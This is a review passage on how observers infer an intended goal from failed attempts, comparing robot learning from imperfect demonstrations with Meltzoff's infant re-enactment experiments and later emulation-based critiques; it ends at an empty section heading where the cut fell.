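# Inferring a demonstrator's intended goal from failed attempts in robots and infants

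## What a failed attempt can show an observer

An onlooker can often tell what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. Psychologists study this ability to find out when children begin to see other people as having purposes. Engineers who teach machines by example are interested in it because the people giving the examples make mistakes. A failed attempt is an action that does not produce the result the person was aiming for. That result is the intended goal, and the observer may never have seen it.

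In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) had an adult sit across a table from an 18-month-old child and appear to try to hang a loop of woven nylon on a prong sticking out of a small screen. The adult lifted the loop towards the prong and dropped it three times. He released it slightly too far to the left, then too far to the right, and then too low, so that it landed directly beneath the prong. He didn't mention having failed or pull a face. Meltzoff points out that the adult was acting, and that his real aim was to look as if he were trying to hang the loop. The goal for the child to infer was therefore fixed in advance, unlike in most everyday failures.

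### Three responses

Now the observer gets the loop. The observer might be a child, an ape, or a robot arm with a camera.

The observer could copy the drop if it assumes that the adult did what he wanted to do. Copying is the correct response if the adult meant to drop the loop, perhaps because this is a game or because dropping is what people do with such loops.

An observer that sees a demonstrator drop a loop could respond by only avoiding the drop. To do this, it must judge that something went wrong, but it doesn't need to know what success would have looked like. It might put the loop on its own wrist, throw it across the room or leave it where it is.

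The observer could also hang the loop on the prong. This response requires the most assumptions about the adult: that he had a goal, that his movements were aimed at it, and that he missed because he was clumsy, not because he meant to. It also produces a specific outcome that nobody has shown the observer.

If the adult meant to drop the loop, an observer that avoids dropping it rules out the outcome he wanted, and hanging the loop on the prong completes a task he was not attempting. So the observer has to decide whether the drop was a failure before it can learn from it as one.

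### Why teachers of machines usually assume success

In robotics, a demonstration is behaviour shown to a robot so that it can learn a task. The robot needs to use it to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. Part of a policy for the loop might be to move forward if the loop is short of the prong and let go if the loop is around it. A reward is a number that scores behaviour, and training changes the policy to increase that number. For the loop, the reward could be 1 when it hangs on the prong and 0 otherwise. Most things people want from machines are harder to score, and Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, give this as a reason for letting people show what they want.

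A robot can learn from a demonstration in two common ways. It can imitate the person, learning a policy directly from their movements, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning, in which it first works out a reward that would explain the person's behaviour and then trains on that reward. Both approaches usually assume that the person did the task well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) states that inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal under the true reward, meaning that no other behaviour would score higher.

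Assuming that the demonstrator is good at the task is convenient because an imitating robot can then treat whatever he does as a way of doing it, without any separate notion of the goal. The assumption is easy to satisfy for simple jobs, since almost anyone can pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, point to harder tasks, such as riding a unicycle or flying a helicopter acrobatically. For these, experimenters either pay a trained expert or spend time learning the skill themselves, and they throw away the recordings of failed attempts. The usual accounts of how long a robot takes to learn leave out this time and expense.

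If the assumption is false and nobody has told the robot, it learns to drop the loop beside the prong, and it fails more reliably the more faithfully it imitates. A less obvious problem arises when the robot combines several attempts. The standard controller that Grollman and Billard describe builds a statistical model of a person's attempts and moves, from each position, at the model's average velocity. Averaging treats every attempt as the correct movement plus some random error. That can be reasonable for successes, but it works for failures only if the errors happen to lie evenly around the correct movement.

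How close the average of several failed attempts comes to the goal depends on whether the errors happen to cancel. Suppose the adult releases the loop six centimetres to the left of the prong, then six centimetres to the right, then six centimetres below it. The average release point is centred and two centimetres low, closer than any of the three attempts. But if he tends to pull left and misses by four, six and eight centimetres on that side, the average is six centimetres to the left. A hundred more attempts with the same bias would only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong location.

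Inferring a reward fails in a different way. The loop has landed on the table three times and never hung on the prong. Kim and colleagues observe that methods which look for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most likely tend to give high scores to whatever the person did often, even when it was not what the person should have done. Such a method could infer that the loop belongs on the table, which would be a sensible inference if the adult were competent at the task.

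### Movements, results and goals

In *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, the psychologists Carpenter and Call separate three sources of information in a demonstration, namely the demonstrator's actions (the bodily movements), the results of those actions, and the goals behind them. An observer can use any one of these or several together. Using only the movements is mimicry, while using all three is what they call imitative learning.

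When the adult succeeds, the three lead to the same place. When he fails, they come apart.

| What the observer takes | After the adult hangs the loop | After the adult drops the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Movements | Lifts the loop and places it on the prong | Lifts the loop and lets go beside the prong |
| Result | Gets the loop onto the prong, by any means | Gets the loop onto the table, by any means |
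| Goal | Gets the loop onto the prong | Gets the loop onto the prong |

This is why psychologists find failures useful. If a toddler watches an adult succeed and then hangs up the loop, the experimenter cannot tell whether the child was following the adult's hands, the loop's final position or the adult's purpose. After a failure, the same behaviour is stronger evidence that the child understood the purpose, because there was no hanging loop to copy. The method also suits children who are too young to explain what they think an adult was doing, since they can show it through their actions. Meltzoff designed his experiment around that.

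Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, stress that an intention cannot be observed. A child who hangs up the loop has done something the adult did not show, but may not have inferred the adult's goal. The child may have learned what can be done with the object from how it moves or ends up (emulation), or the demonstration may merely have drawn attention to part of the object, here the prong (stimulus enhancement).

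Meltzoff distinguishes three things "goal" can mean: the end state of a physical pattern (loop on prong), the goal of an act (what the lifting is for), and an intention, the mental state that causes the adult to lift the loop. A child could understand what the lifting is for without having any notion of other people's minds. For a robot that has to finish the task, knowing the goal of the act is enough, and it doesn't need to represent a mind behind the act.

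Carpenter and Call later added a fourth source, context, because the surroundings change what the other three mean. If a person uses a rake to pull in food and the food turns out to be rotten, an observer may conclude that the person wanted something other than the food. In the loop scene, the prong is part of the context. Without it, the adult would just be dropping a loop on a table, even if he moved in exactly the same way. *The question of 'what to imitate'* (Carpenter and Call, 2007), a chapter addressed to robot builders, gives the example of someone who pushes a lever with his foot. A robot told to imitate him should perhaps use its foot too. But if the man used his foot only because his arms are broken, the robot may do better to use its hands. Carpenter and Call argue that a robot should often adopt the goal instead, because this is more useful, and copy movements and results only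 where they are intended and matter to the task.

### Evidence of intent and examples to avoid

An observer that has recognised the dropped loop as a failure can learn not to repeat that behaviour, or it can use the drop to work out what the demonstrator intended so that it can complete the act.

Early robotics work on failed demonstrations mostly had the robot avoid the person's mistakes. *Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) treats a failed demonstration as an example of what not to do, and examines two methods that steer the robot away from the person's mistakes. The robot needs no theory about the person, but each mistake rules out very little. If the person drops a loop three times, the robot can exclude three release points, or three small regions if it generalises a little. Everything else it could do with the loop remains possible, so something other than the failures has to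 define success.

Even a large collection of failed attempts is hard to interpret without other information about the goal. Grollman and Billard note that a dense cluster of attempts in one spot could mean that the person thought success was close, or that the person had exhausted the possibilities there and the robot should look elsewhere. A programmer can supply the missing information by writing a reward function, or a person can watch the robot's own attempts and either stop it when one works or grade each as better or worse than the last. Successful demonstrations can also help, if there are any. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a method by Shiarlis and colleagues that trains a policy to resemble the successes in certain measurable features while differing from the failures.

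*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that earlier methods that learn by avoiding failed demonstrations need someone to label those demonstrations as failures. One of them also needs a person to sort the attempts by whether they overshoot or undershoot the goal. Whoever does the labelling already knows the goal, which is partly why the robot doesn't have to infer it.

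An observer that treats a failed attempt as evidence of intent has to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do. If the robot infers that the adult was trying to hang the loop on the prong, it has both a target and a way to check its own attempts. Schwarzer and colleagues similarly propose treating behaviour as an indication of a person's goals, which even a poor attempt can provide, whereas most earlier work treats it as an attempt to achieve those goals as well as possible.

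A failed attempt can also mislead an observer about the goal. The same three drops could come from an adult who wants the loop on the prong but has bad aim, or from one who wants it on the table and has excellent aim. To explain this ambiguity, Schwarzer and colleagues cite a general result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that behaviour alone does not determine both what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions, and that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. The observer has to assume something about people, for instance that those who carry loops up to prongs usually want them there and that hands slip. Computational models make such assumptions explicit as probabilities. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred goal can be wrong too.

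This ambiguity can also arise without failure. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019) discusses a person who moves a box of crackers during a kitchen task. The move puts the box in the storage area and also gets it out of the way of something else, so its final position doesn't show which result the person wanted. The paper uses the path of the movement to help decide, assuming that the demonstrator is trying to communicate the goal clearly. That may well be true of a teacher, but someone who fumbles a loop isn't doing so to communicate a goal, so the observer has less evidence of what they intended.

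The errors also have different consequences. A robot that wrongly avoids a movement loses an option and may search for longer than necessary, whereas a robot with the wrong goal can carry out the wrong task competently and will then score it as a success. So although a failure yields more when used as evidence of intent, I would not call that use simply better.

An observer can also combine the two uses. Grollman and Billard (2012) point out that failures are examples of what not to do, that they indicate roughly what the person thinks success looks like, and that their spread suggests how widely to search. A robot following this advice would try release points near the adult's three drops without repeating any of them, so it would already be assuming that the adult was roughly on the right track.

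In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) instead divide the attempt in time. They object that copying a whole failed attempt includes its bad ending, while avoiding all of it discards a useful beginning. Their humanoid robot imitates the early part of a person's movement and then works towards an outcome inferred from the video. In the loop example, the robot would keep the adult's grasp and lift, discard the release, and aim for the prong. It would have to stop imitating him before his fingers open, so its designers need a way to tell which part of the movement still served his goal.

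## Toddlers complete acts they saw an adult fail to do

Meltzoff chose one completed action, called the target act, for each of five objects. For the loop, the target act was hanging it on the prong. In his test, the behavioral re-enactment procedure, a child watches an adult try and fail to perform the target act, then gets the object. A scorer records whether the child performs the act.

Forty children took part in the first experiment, all within a week of turning 18 months, and each sat on a parent's lap. Meltzoff's laboratory had built the objects specially, so no child could have played with them before.

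### How the adult failed

The dumbbell consisted of two wooden cubes, each with a plastic tube attached. One tube fitted tightly inside the other, so it took a hard pull to separate them. The adult gripped both cubes and pulled, but one hand slipped off the end. He did this three times, alternating hands, and the toy stayed in one piece.

One object was a box with a slightly recessed button that set off a buzzer, and a small stick for pressing it. The adult brought the stick down to the left of the button, then to the right, then above it, so the children never heard the buzzer. He also failed to put a string of beads into a cylinder. He first let the tip of the string cross the rim before the beads fell outside, then released them too far forward, and finally scraped his loosely closed hand over the opening so that they spilled onto the table. The last object was a clear plastic square with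 a hole that fitted over a short wooden dowel. The adult held the square at a tilt and missed the dowel on the left, on the right and in front.

The three attempts with each object took about 20 seconds, and the adult kept the object out of the child's reach until he had finished. The child then had 20 seconds with it, counted from the first touch. The adult could call the child's name or say "it's your turn", but could not say "copy me" or name the action. As with the loop, neither his words nor his face showed that he had failed. He also didn't look pleased when he showed other children the successful act, so the two kinds of demonstration did not differ in emotion.

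### What the other groups were for

Meltzoff randomly assigned ten children to each of four groups. One group saw the failed attempts, another saw the adult succeed, and the other two were controls.

Children in the first control group received the objects without any demonstration. Toddlers can sometimes guess how to use objects just from looking at them, and four of the ten children in this group put a stick and a button together.

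The second control group saw the adult handle the objects for as long as in the demonstrations, but without appearing to attempt the target act. This controlled for the possibility that children explore a toy more after an adult has touched it. The adult pushed the ends of the dumbbell inwards, slid the stick across the face of the box and over the button, and moved the plastic square along its base on one edge. He slid the loop along the top of the screen, past the prong. In his last movement with the loop, he let it fall directly beneath the prong, where it also landed on the third failed attempt, but the movement before the fall did not look like an effort to hang it.

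Meltzoff made a new tape containing only the 20-second response periods so that the scorer would not know which group a child belonged to. A second person rescored a quarter of the children and disagreed about one target act in 50 trials.

### Failed attempts worked about as well as successes

Children who saw the failed attempts performed an average of 4.00 of the five target acts, and those who saw the adult succeed averaged 3.80. Children who saw no demonstration averaged 1.20, and those who saw the adult handle the objects in other ways averaged 1.00. The table shows how many of the ten children in each group performed each act.

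| Target act | Failed attempts | Full demonstration | No demonstration | Other handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the dumbbell apart | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Press the button with the stick | 9 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Hang the loop on the prong | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Put the beads in the cylinder | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Fit the square over the dowel | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The gap between the demonstration groups and the controls is hard to attribute to chance. Eight of the ten children who saw failures performed four or five target acts, and no control child performed more than three. The similarity between the two demonstration groups' scores, 4.00 and 3.80, is weaker evidence, because with only ten children per group the study could easily have missed a real but modest advantage for the full demonstration. The square was difficult for everyone. Meltzoff attributes this to dexterity, because children in both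 demonstration groups tried to fit it over the dowel but couldn't.

He also timed the children to see whether they were finding the target act by trial and error. Those who saw failures took an average of 5.10 seconds to perform the act after first touching the object, and those who saw successes took 3.97 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. He looked for trial and error on the tapes and found none. The children also did not need practice at interpreting this adult, since eight of the ten in each demonstration group performed the target act with the first object, compared with five of the 20 control children.

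Meltzoff thinks it unlikely that the children were trying to copy the adult's misses and succeeded by accident, partly because letting the square slide past the dowel takes less skill than fitting it on. With the dumbbell, the children's hands sometimes slipped off, as the adult's had, and they immediately pulled harder until the toy came apart. A child who was copying the slip would have had no reason to keep pulling.

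### Toddlers also copied pointless movements

Meltzoff had not expected the children in the other-handling group to learn anything from what they saw. But during the study he noticed that they were pushing the dumbbell inwards and sliding the loop along the screen, so he had these acts scored too. Nine of the ten children in that group copied at least one, compared with two of the 30 children in the other groups. The other-handling group copied an average of 2.6 of the five acts.

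Toddlers were evidently able and willing to copy odd movements, so inability or reluctance probably doesn't explain why they completed the failed acts. Dropping a loop beside a prong is no harder than sliding it along the edge of a screen, yet Meltzoff reports that the children who saw the loop dropped hung it up instead. Both results are consistent with toddlers doing what the adult seemed to intend. Pushing the ends of a dumbbell together looks deliberate, if pointless, while a hand slipping off looks like a mistake.

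The scoring leaves some doubt because the scorer recorded target acts and the control group's arbitrary acts but did not count copied misses. A child who dropped the loop beside the prong and then hung it up within the 20 seconds would have scored the same as one who hung it up straight away. Huang and colleagues, who question whether the children were reading intentions at all, later recorded each child's first action separately.

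### A mechanical hand that slipped

In a second experiment with 60 more 18-month-olds, Meltzoff tested whether the movements alone suggest pulling the dumbbell apart, regardless of what makes them. Thirty watched a woman try to pull the dumbbell apart and lose her grip. The other 30 watched a device, worked from behind by an experimenter, with two upright arms that each ended in a pair of pincers. The pincers held the dumbbell by its ends, moved outwards and slipped off on alternate sides, as the woman's hands did. A light spring made the pincers close when they slipped, like fingers.

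Of the children who watched the woman, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. As far as Meltzoff could tell, the device had not frightened or bored them. Both groups watched for more than 98% of the demonstration, and no child fussed or turned round to look at a parent. Meltzoff and Williamson (2010), summarising the work in *The Importance of Imitation for Theories of Social-Cognitive Development*, add that children who saw the device readily picked up the toy but separated it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

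So the path of the movement was not enough to suggest the target act. It is less clear that the children saw a goal in the woman's movements and none in the machine's, because Meltzoff had no group that watched the pincers succeed. Toddlers may just learn less from machines. Meltzoff and Williamson describe a study by Slaughter and Corbett that supports this possibility. Infants aged 12 and 18 months performed more target acts after watching a person or bare human hands produce a result than after watching pincers or hands in mittens do the same. Those infants saw the outcome, so the need to infer a hidden goal cannot explain the difference.

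### What Meltzoff claimed, and where he stopped

Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds interpret the actions of people, but not the movements of objects, in terms of goals and intentions.

He considered whether the toddlers might only be continuing a physical pattern, as someone watching a rolling ball can predict where it will be next. The failed attempts were designed to make that difficult. Each one missed in a different direction, usually by the same distance, so successive attempts did not get closer to the target. After the stick had landed to the left of the button, to the right and above it, an observer extending the pattern might well expect it to land below.

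Meltzoff thought the results showed more than pattern-following, but they could not settle whether the toddlers understood only what the adult's act was for or also credited the adult with a mental state that caused it. He borrowed a distinction from the philosopher John Searle to describe what that mental state might be. A prior intention is a plan made before acting, such as "I will do x". An intention in action is present while a person moves on purpose, whether or not they planned to. Meltzoff doubted that 18-month-olds think about other people's plans. He thought they might recognise intentions in action, but allowed that they may have "stopped short and simply interpreted the goals of the actions".

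Meltzoff did not credit the toddlers with an understanding of beliefs either. A child can see that an adult wants the loop on the prong without knowing that the adult could be mistaken about where the prong is. In the studies he cites, children reach this understanding between about three and five years of age.

### Twelve-month-olds seldom finish the act

Meltzoff expected the ability to depend on age. He suggested that infants first understand intentions in simple body movements, then in actions on objects, and only later in the use of one object on another. Children's understanding of tools changes sharply around 15 to 18 months, so a younger infant watching the stick miss the button might watch the arm move without seeing an attempt to use a tool.

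Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, repeated Meltzoff's test with infants of 12 and 18 months. The 18-month-olds completed the failed acts, as the infants in Meltzoff's study had, but the 12-month-olds seldom did.

Bellagamba and Tomasello also let some infants see only the result of the target act, such as the two halves of the dumbbell lying on the table. At both ages, these infants produced fewer target acts than those who watched the whole action. Huang and colleagues report that seeing only the result also helped the 18-month-olds less than watching the failed attempts. But the infants who saw only the result had not seen the object beforehand, so they may not have realised that anyone had changed it.

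Twelve-month-olds may understand goals even if they fail the re-enactment test. To pass, an infant has to work out what the adult wanted and then come up with an action that nobody has shown, and a 12-month-old might manage only the first step. Sakkalou (2013) dates the beginnings of selective imitation of goals and intentions to around the first birthday, and Meltzoff and Williamson describe simpler tests that infants too young for the re-enactment procedure can pass. In one, an adult strains to reach one of two toys, and infants who watch this tend to choose the same toy. The goal is a visible object, so they don't have to imagine it.

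Meltzoff and Williamson also mention Nielsen's finding that 12-month-olds were more likely to use a tool if an adult had first failed without it. Those infants used the failure more as an example of a method to avoid than as evidence of an unseen goal, which may be easier.

### A puppet and a robot as the one who fails

The pincers lacked many of the woman's features, including a face, a gaze, and attention to other people. *Development of Mentalizing and Communication* (Itakura, 2008) discusses two studies that gave a nonhuman demonstrator some of these features.

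Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn (2001) used an orangutan-like puppet that had eyes and a nose but no mouth. It seemed to move by itself, and it reacted to what the infant did. Infants of 15 months completed acts that the puppet had failed to finish. They also tried to communicate with it more often than with a similar object that had no face and did not move. A demonstrator doesn't have to be human for infants to complete its failed acts. But the puppet both had eyes and behaved socially, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

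Itakura and his colleagues tried to separate them, using a robot called Robovie that had eyes and mechanical arms. Children between 24 and 35 months old watched videos in which Robovie handled a dumbbell, a cup with beads, and a peg with an elastic band. In some videos it succeeded. In others the dumbbell stayed whole, the beads fell outside the cup and the band landed on the table. An adult was present in every video, but Robovie made eye contact with this adult before and after the action for only half of the demonstration groups. A fifth group received the objects without seeing a video.

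The children copied the robot's successful acts whether or not it had made eye contact, but completed its failed acts only if it had. Itakura concludes that the robot has to use its eyes to interact with someone, not just have them.

This is better evidence than the pincer experiment, because it includes the successes that Meltzoff left out. The children who saw no eye contact were willing to learn from a robot and could follow what it did on a screen, yet they did not complete the acts it failed to do. It is less clear why eye contact made a difference. The children may have taken it as a sign that Robovie had goals, or that it was trying to show somebody something. All the children were at least six months older than Meltzoff's, so an 18-month-old might respond differently.

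Itakura concludes in Ritsumeikan University's *Understanding Human Nature through Interactions between Children and Robots* that if children are responding to a signal as simple as eye contact, robots that interact with them may not need to look human.

### Lower scores in a larger group

Infants in Meltzoff's failed-attempt group completed an average of 80% of the acts, which is high compared with later results. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *I wanna be like you*, tested 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months at Concordia University in Montreal and scored 72 of them on a version of Meltzoff's test, which they call the unfulfilled intentions task. These infants completed 50% of the acts. They did best with the beads (72%), followed by the dumbbell (48%), the prong (44%) and the square (35%). Dragon and Poulin-Dubois cite two other studies of 18-month-olds, with averages of 55% and 36%.

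Even 50% is about twice the rate in Meltzoff's control groups, but the comparison is loose because every infant in the Concordia study played with each pair of objects for 20 seconds before the demonstration, and some may have discovered the target act on their own. Meltzoff's experiment is still good evidence that failed attempts can prompt toddlers to complete an act, though its 80% figure is a poor estimate of how often they will.

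In one of two other imitation tests, the same infants had to repeat a three-step sequence in the right order, such as putting a pillow, a teddy bear and a blanket into a toy crib. Scores on this test and on the failed acts had a weak correlation of 0.24, so one score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation was no longer statistically significant once Dragon and Poulin-Dubois corrected for the number of comparisons. Among the 58 infants who completed every task, the correlation was 0.37. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois suggest that both tests draw on learning how to do something from another person. Each infant had only five trials of one test and two of the other, so individual scores are imprecise, which would tend to hide a stronger correlation.

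The other test measured overimitation, the copying of steps that serve no purpose, such as tapping on the lid of a box before opening it to get a toy. Infants' scores on this test had no significant link with their scores on the failed acts. They copied the useless step on only about 16% of trials, but copied 89% of the useful steps. In Meltzoff's control group, by contrast, nine children out of ten copied something pointless. Those children had seen the adult do nothing else with the objects, whereas the Concordia infants could see that opening the box produced a toy. The Concordia infants may have left out the tapping because it didn't help to get the toy. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois also consider a simpler explanation, that a useless step in the middle of a longer sequence was too much for infants of this age.

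## Do toddlers read intention, or learn how the objects work?

When Meltzoff's adult failed to put the beads in the cylinder, he first let the tip of the string cross the rim. Children in a control group watched him drop the same beads on the table beside the cylinder, without touching it. The groups therefore differed both in whether the adult seemed to be trying and in whether they saw the beads touch the cylinder. Huang and colleagues argue that differences of this kind could explain why children finish failed acts, even if they don't know what the adult intended.

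### Two simpler explanations

One alternative to reading intention is stimulus enhancement, in which the demonstration draws the infant's attention to the objects. Meltzoff controlled for attention to the beads by having the adult pick them up in both groups, but he did not control for attention to the beads and the rim together. Charman (2002) argues that the adult's handling of the objects in the control group could produce stimulus enhancement, but that this alone is not enough to make infants perform the target acts.

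The other alternative is emulation, in which the infant learns what can be done with the objects, or what psychologists call their affordances. In the failed attempts with the plastic square, the adult held it almost flat as the hole missed the dowel. In the control handling, he stood it on edge and slid it along the base. An infant who watched the nearly flat square could notice, without thinking about the adult, that the hole would fit over the dowel.

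Seeing the parts close together cannot be the whole explanation. In Meltzoff's control group, the tip of the stick passed right over the button, yet only one child in ten went on to press it. Emulation explains this result better. The adult held the stick flat for the control group but brought its tip down onto the box in the failed attempts, which looks much more like pressing.

### A screen in front of the adult's hands

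Huang and colleagues tested 40 infants in London, aged 19 months on average, with copies of Meltzoff's five objects. One group of ten saw his full demonstration, another saw his failed attempts and a third saw his other handling. For the fourth group, the experimenter showed the object for ten seconds, put up a cardboard barrier, performed the target act behind it, then removed the barrier and showed the result for ten seconds. These infants saw the loop lying on the table and later hanging on the prong, but they never saw anyone move it. With the box, the barrier stayed up and they only heard the buzzer.

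A second experiment, with 40 infants of about 17 months, replaced the other-handling group with a new one. In the new group, the experimenter held the parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds, with the loop in front of the prong or the beads above the cylinder, and then put them back. He held the dumbbell by both ends without pulling. He gave only one demonstration per object, in case repetition looked like a series of failures.

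The table shows how often infants performed the target act, either at any point in the 20 seconds or as the first thing they did.

| What the infants saw | Experiment 1, within 20 seconds | Experiment 1, first action | Experiment 2, within 20 seconds | Experiment 2, first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Start and end states only | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
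| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% | 28% |
| Other handling | 25% | 12% | – | – |

Within the 20 seconds, infants who saw only the start and end states and infants who saw the parts held close together both did about as well as those who saw the failed attempts. Huang and colleagues conclude that infants can work out the target acts without reading anyone's intention. They prefer this explanation because it is simpler, since it requires infants to represent the properties of objects but not what another person has in mind.

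A few infants pressed the button with a finger instead of the stick. All those who did this as their first action had either heard the buzzer from behind the barrier or seen the other handling. They had found their own way to make the noise, as one would expect if they had learned about the box and not about a person's way of using it.

### Counting the first action

In pilot work, Huang and colleagues saw that infants often did several things within the 20 seconds, and sometimes the target act came second or third. They reasoned that infants who had learned the act from the adult should do it straight away, while those still exploring the object would do other things first. They therefore recorded the first action separately, classifying it as the target act, a copy of the failed attempt, a copy of the other handling, or something else.

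Judged by infants' first act, failed attempts look much less effective than full demonstrations. Infants who had seen the full demonstration began with the target act about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as those who had seen failed attempts. In the first experiment, the failed-attempt group did not differ significantly even from the group that saw other handling. Most infants who had seen a failed attempt began with something unrelated. Huang and colleagues suggest that these infants may have discovered the target act while exploring the object.

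The first action is a strict test of whether an infant has inferred a goal, though. An infant who has worked out that the loop belongs on the prong may still turn it over a few times before hanging it up, especially at 19 months.

The timing also fits poorly with discovery through play. In the first experiment, infants who succeeded after seeing failed attempts took an average of 5.9 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds after the full demonstration and 10.9 seconds after other handling of the objects. If the failed-attempt group had needed to discover the act themselves, they should have taken longer. Huang and colleagues think the order of actions is a better guide than speed. In their second experiment, the failed-attempt group took 8.4 seconds and the full-demonstration group 6.1 seconds, but the groups' times did not differ significantly.

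### Problems with the comparison

The argument for emulation depends heavily on two groups having similar scores, and groups of ten are too small to establish that. In the first experiment, the failed-attempt group averaged 54% and the screened group 48%. Individual infants varied so widely that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 19 percentage points in the screened group's favour to 31 points in the failed-attempt group's favour. Reliably detecting a real advantage of 20 points, or one target act in five, would take about 30 infants per group. The screened group's score was also not significantly different from the other-handling group's, so the screened infants may have learned little.

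Even if the two scores were equal, the infants could have reached them in different ways. The screened group had seen the loop hanging on the prong, but the failed-attempt group had not and must have got the idea from something else. Huang and colleagues suggest that watching the relevant parts move near each other reveals the same affordance. This is plausible, but the screened group saw no movement, so its score cannot confirm it.

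The infants who saw the parts held close together are a better comparison, because they never saw a completed act. But the second experiment had no group that saw the objects handled in other ways and no group that received them without a demonstration, so it is hard to know how much of the infants' 48% came from what they had watched. The nearest baseline is the 25% from the first experiment, whose infants were almost two months older.

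It is also doubtful that this display removed the adult's apparent goal. A person who holds a loop a centimetre from a prong for ten seconds looks as if he is about to hang it up. Showing this only once avoids the appearance of repeated failure, but it could still look like an interrupted attempt. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a different problem. Bringing the parts together may also have taught the infants how those parts move, so the display does not separate stimulus enhancement from emulation.

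Huang and colleagues also point to an action that infants rarely copied. The experimenter deliberately slid the loop along the board, so infants who reproduce intended actions should also copy this one. In the other-handling group, infants did so in only 6% of their first actions, or 10% counting their second actions as well. Huang and colleagues conclude that infants rarely copy an action unless it suits the object.

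But Meltzoff's other-handling group copied about half of these acts. Some of the difference may come from scoring, since Meltzoff counted copies made at any point in the 20 seconds. The result still weakens the argument, which depends on infants being generally reluctant to copy odd handling.

The London infants also completed fewer of the acts they had seen fail than Meltzoff's infants did (54% and 44%, against 80%), although the two groups did about equally well after a full demonstration. Huang and colleagues suggest that their stricter categories may have excluded near misses, but counting all the near misses they report among the first two actions would raise neither figure above 60%. They also say they may have performed the failed attempts differently from Meltzoff.

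### The dumbbell

Meltzoff later accepted that some of his objects might contain clues about what to do with them, but argued that the dumbbell does not, because the adult brings no parts together and the toy looks the same before and after his hand slips. Eight of the ten children who saw this failed attempt pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with four of the ten who saw it handled differently. But a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

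The pincer experiment is stronger evidence because it was larger. If infants learned only from the object's movement, the woman's hands and the pincers should have had similar effects, but they did not.

Meltzoff has since written that infants do pull the dumbbell apart after watching the device succeed, which would largely answer the concern that toddlers just learn less from machines. But he gives no figures, and the 1995 paper he cites doesn't describe a group that watched the device succeed.

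Huang and colleagues also object that an infant who sees a loop fall has no obvious way of knowing that the adult didn't mean to drop it. They mention that Meltzoff had tried to address this with a dumbbell that cannot be opened, in a study cited by Meltzoff, Gopnik and Repacholi (1999). Every infant's hands will slip off such a toy, but only infants who wanted to open it should keep trying.

Meltzoff reports a related test with a dumbbell too big for 18-month-olds to grip as the adult had. After watching the adult's hands slide off, the infants didn't imitate the slip. Some held one end between their knees and pulled the other upwards with both hands, while others pushed outwards against the inner faces of the cubes at the ends. This is good evidence that they were trying to produce a result rather than copy a movement, but weaker evidence about where they got the idea. Meltzoff does not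 say how many infants did this, or what infants who had seen no failed attempt did with the big dumbbell.

In *Origins of Theory of Mind, Cognition and Communication*, Meltzoff (1999) reports that infants begin to complete an act that an adult has tried and failed to do at about 15 months, and that nine-month-olds do not. Nine-month-olds can copy the same kind of act when the adult succeeds, so clumsiness is probably not the obstacle. They may be unable to infer an unfulfilled goal, or they may not yet be able to pick up an affordance from an incomplete movement.

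### Failed attempts with nobody holding the objects

Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects*, edited videos to try to separate the person from the objects. They tested infants of about 17 months in Hualien, Taiwan, again in groups of ten. After checking that infants could learn the acts from a screen, they digitally removed the demonstrator from one version of each successful act, so that, for example, the stick rose and pressed the button by itself. In another version, they removed the moving object and left the hands miming the action. Both versions began with a still picture of the objects and ended with one of the finished result.

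Infants who saw only the objects move performed 64% of the target acts within 20 seconds, about the same as the 60% for infants who saw the unedited video. Those who saw only the hands performed 30%, not significantly more than the 16% for infants who saw just the starting picture.

These figures raise a problem for the earlier screen experiment. The infants who watched the miming hands had also seen the start and end states, but this did not help them much. Huang and Charman conclude that seeing the end state is not enough on its own, though the hands may have distracted these infants from it.

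Huang and Charman then edited the failed attempts in the same way, so that the stick rose, moved towards the box and came down beside the button with nobody holding it. Infants who watched the edited attempts never saw the finished result, yet they performed 56% of the target acts, compared with 60% for another group that saw the objects move successfully. This is the best evidence for emulation, because it avoids the main weakness of the screen experiment. It shows that, for at least some objects, infants can work out the target act without seeing a person try it.

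Seeing a person's effort may still make a difference to infants. This last experiment had no group that watched the same failed attempts with the person visible, so we can't tell whether seeing him would have raised the score. The opening picture also showed the demonstrator's hands beside the objects. A stick that repeatedly rises and comes down near a button may itself appear to have a goal. Infants will complete a puppet's failed acts, so they don't attribute goals only to people.

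The dumbbell was again an exception. None of the ten infants pulled it apart as their first action after the edited failed attempt, though four did so within 20 seconds. After the video in which it came apart by itself, five pulled it apart as their first action and seven did so within 20 seconds. Huang and Charman point out that the dumbbell had stayed whole in the failed attempt, so the infants had little sign that it had separate parts. This fits with Meltzoff's pincer result. Infants seem to learn a good deal from how objects move when an act puts one into or onto another, but they seem to need to see a person act when nothing about the object changes.

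### Three-year-olds copied the misses

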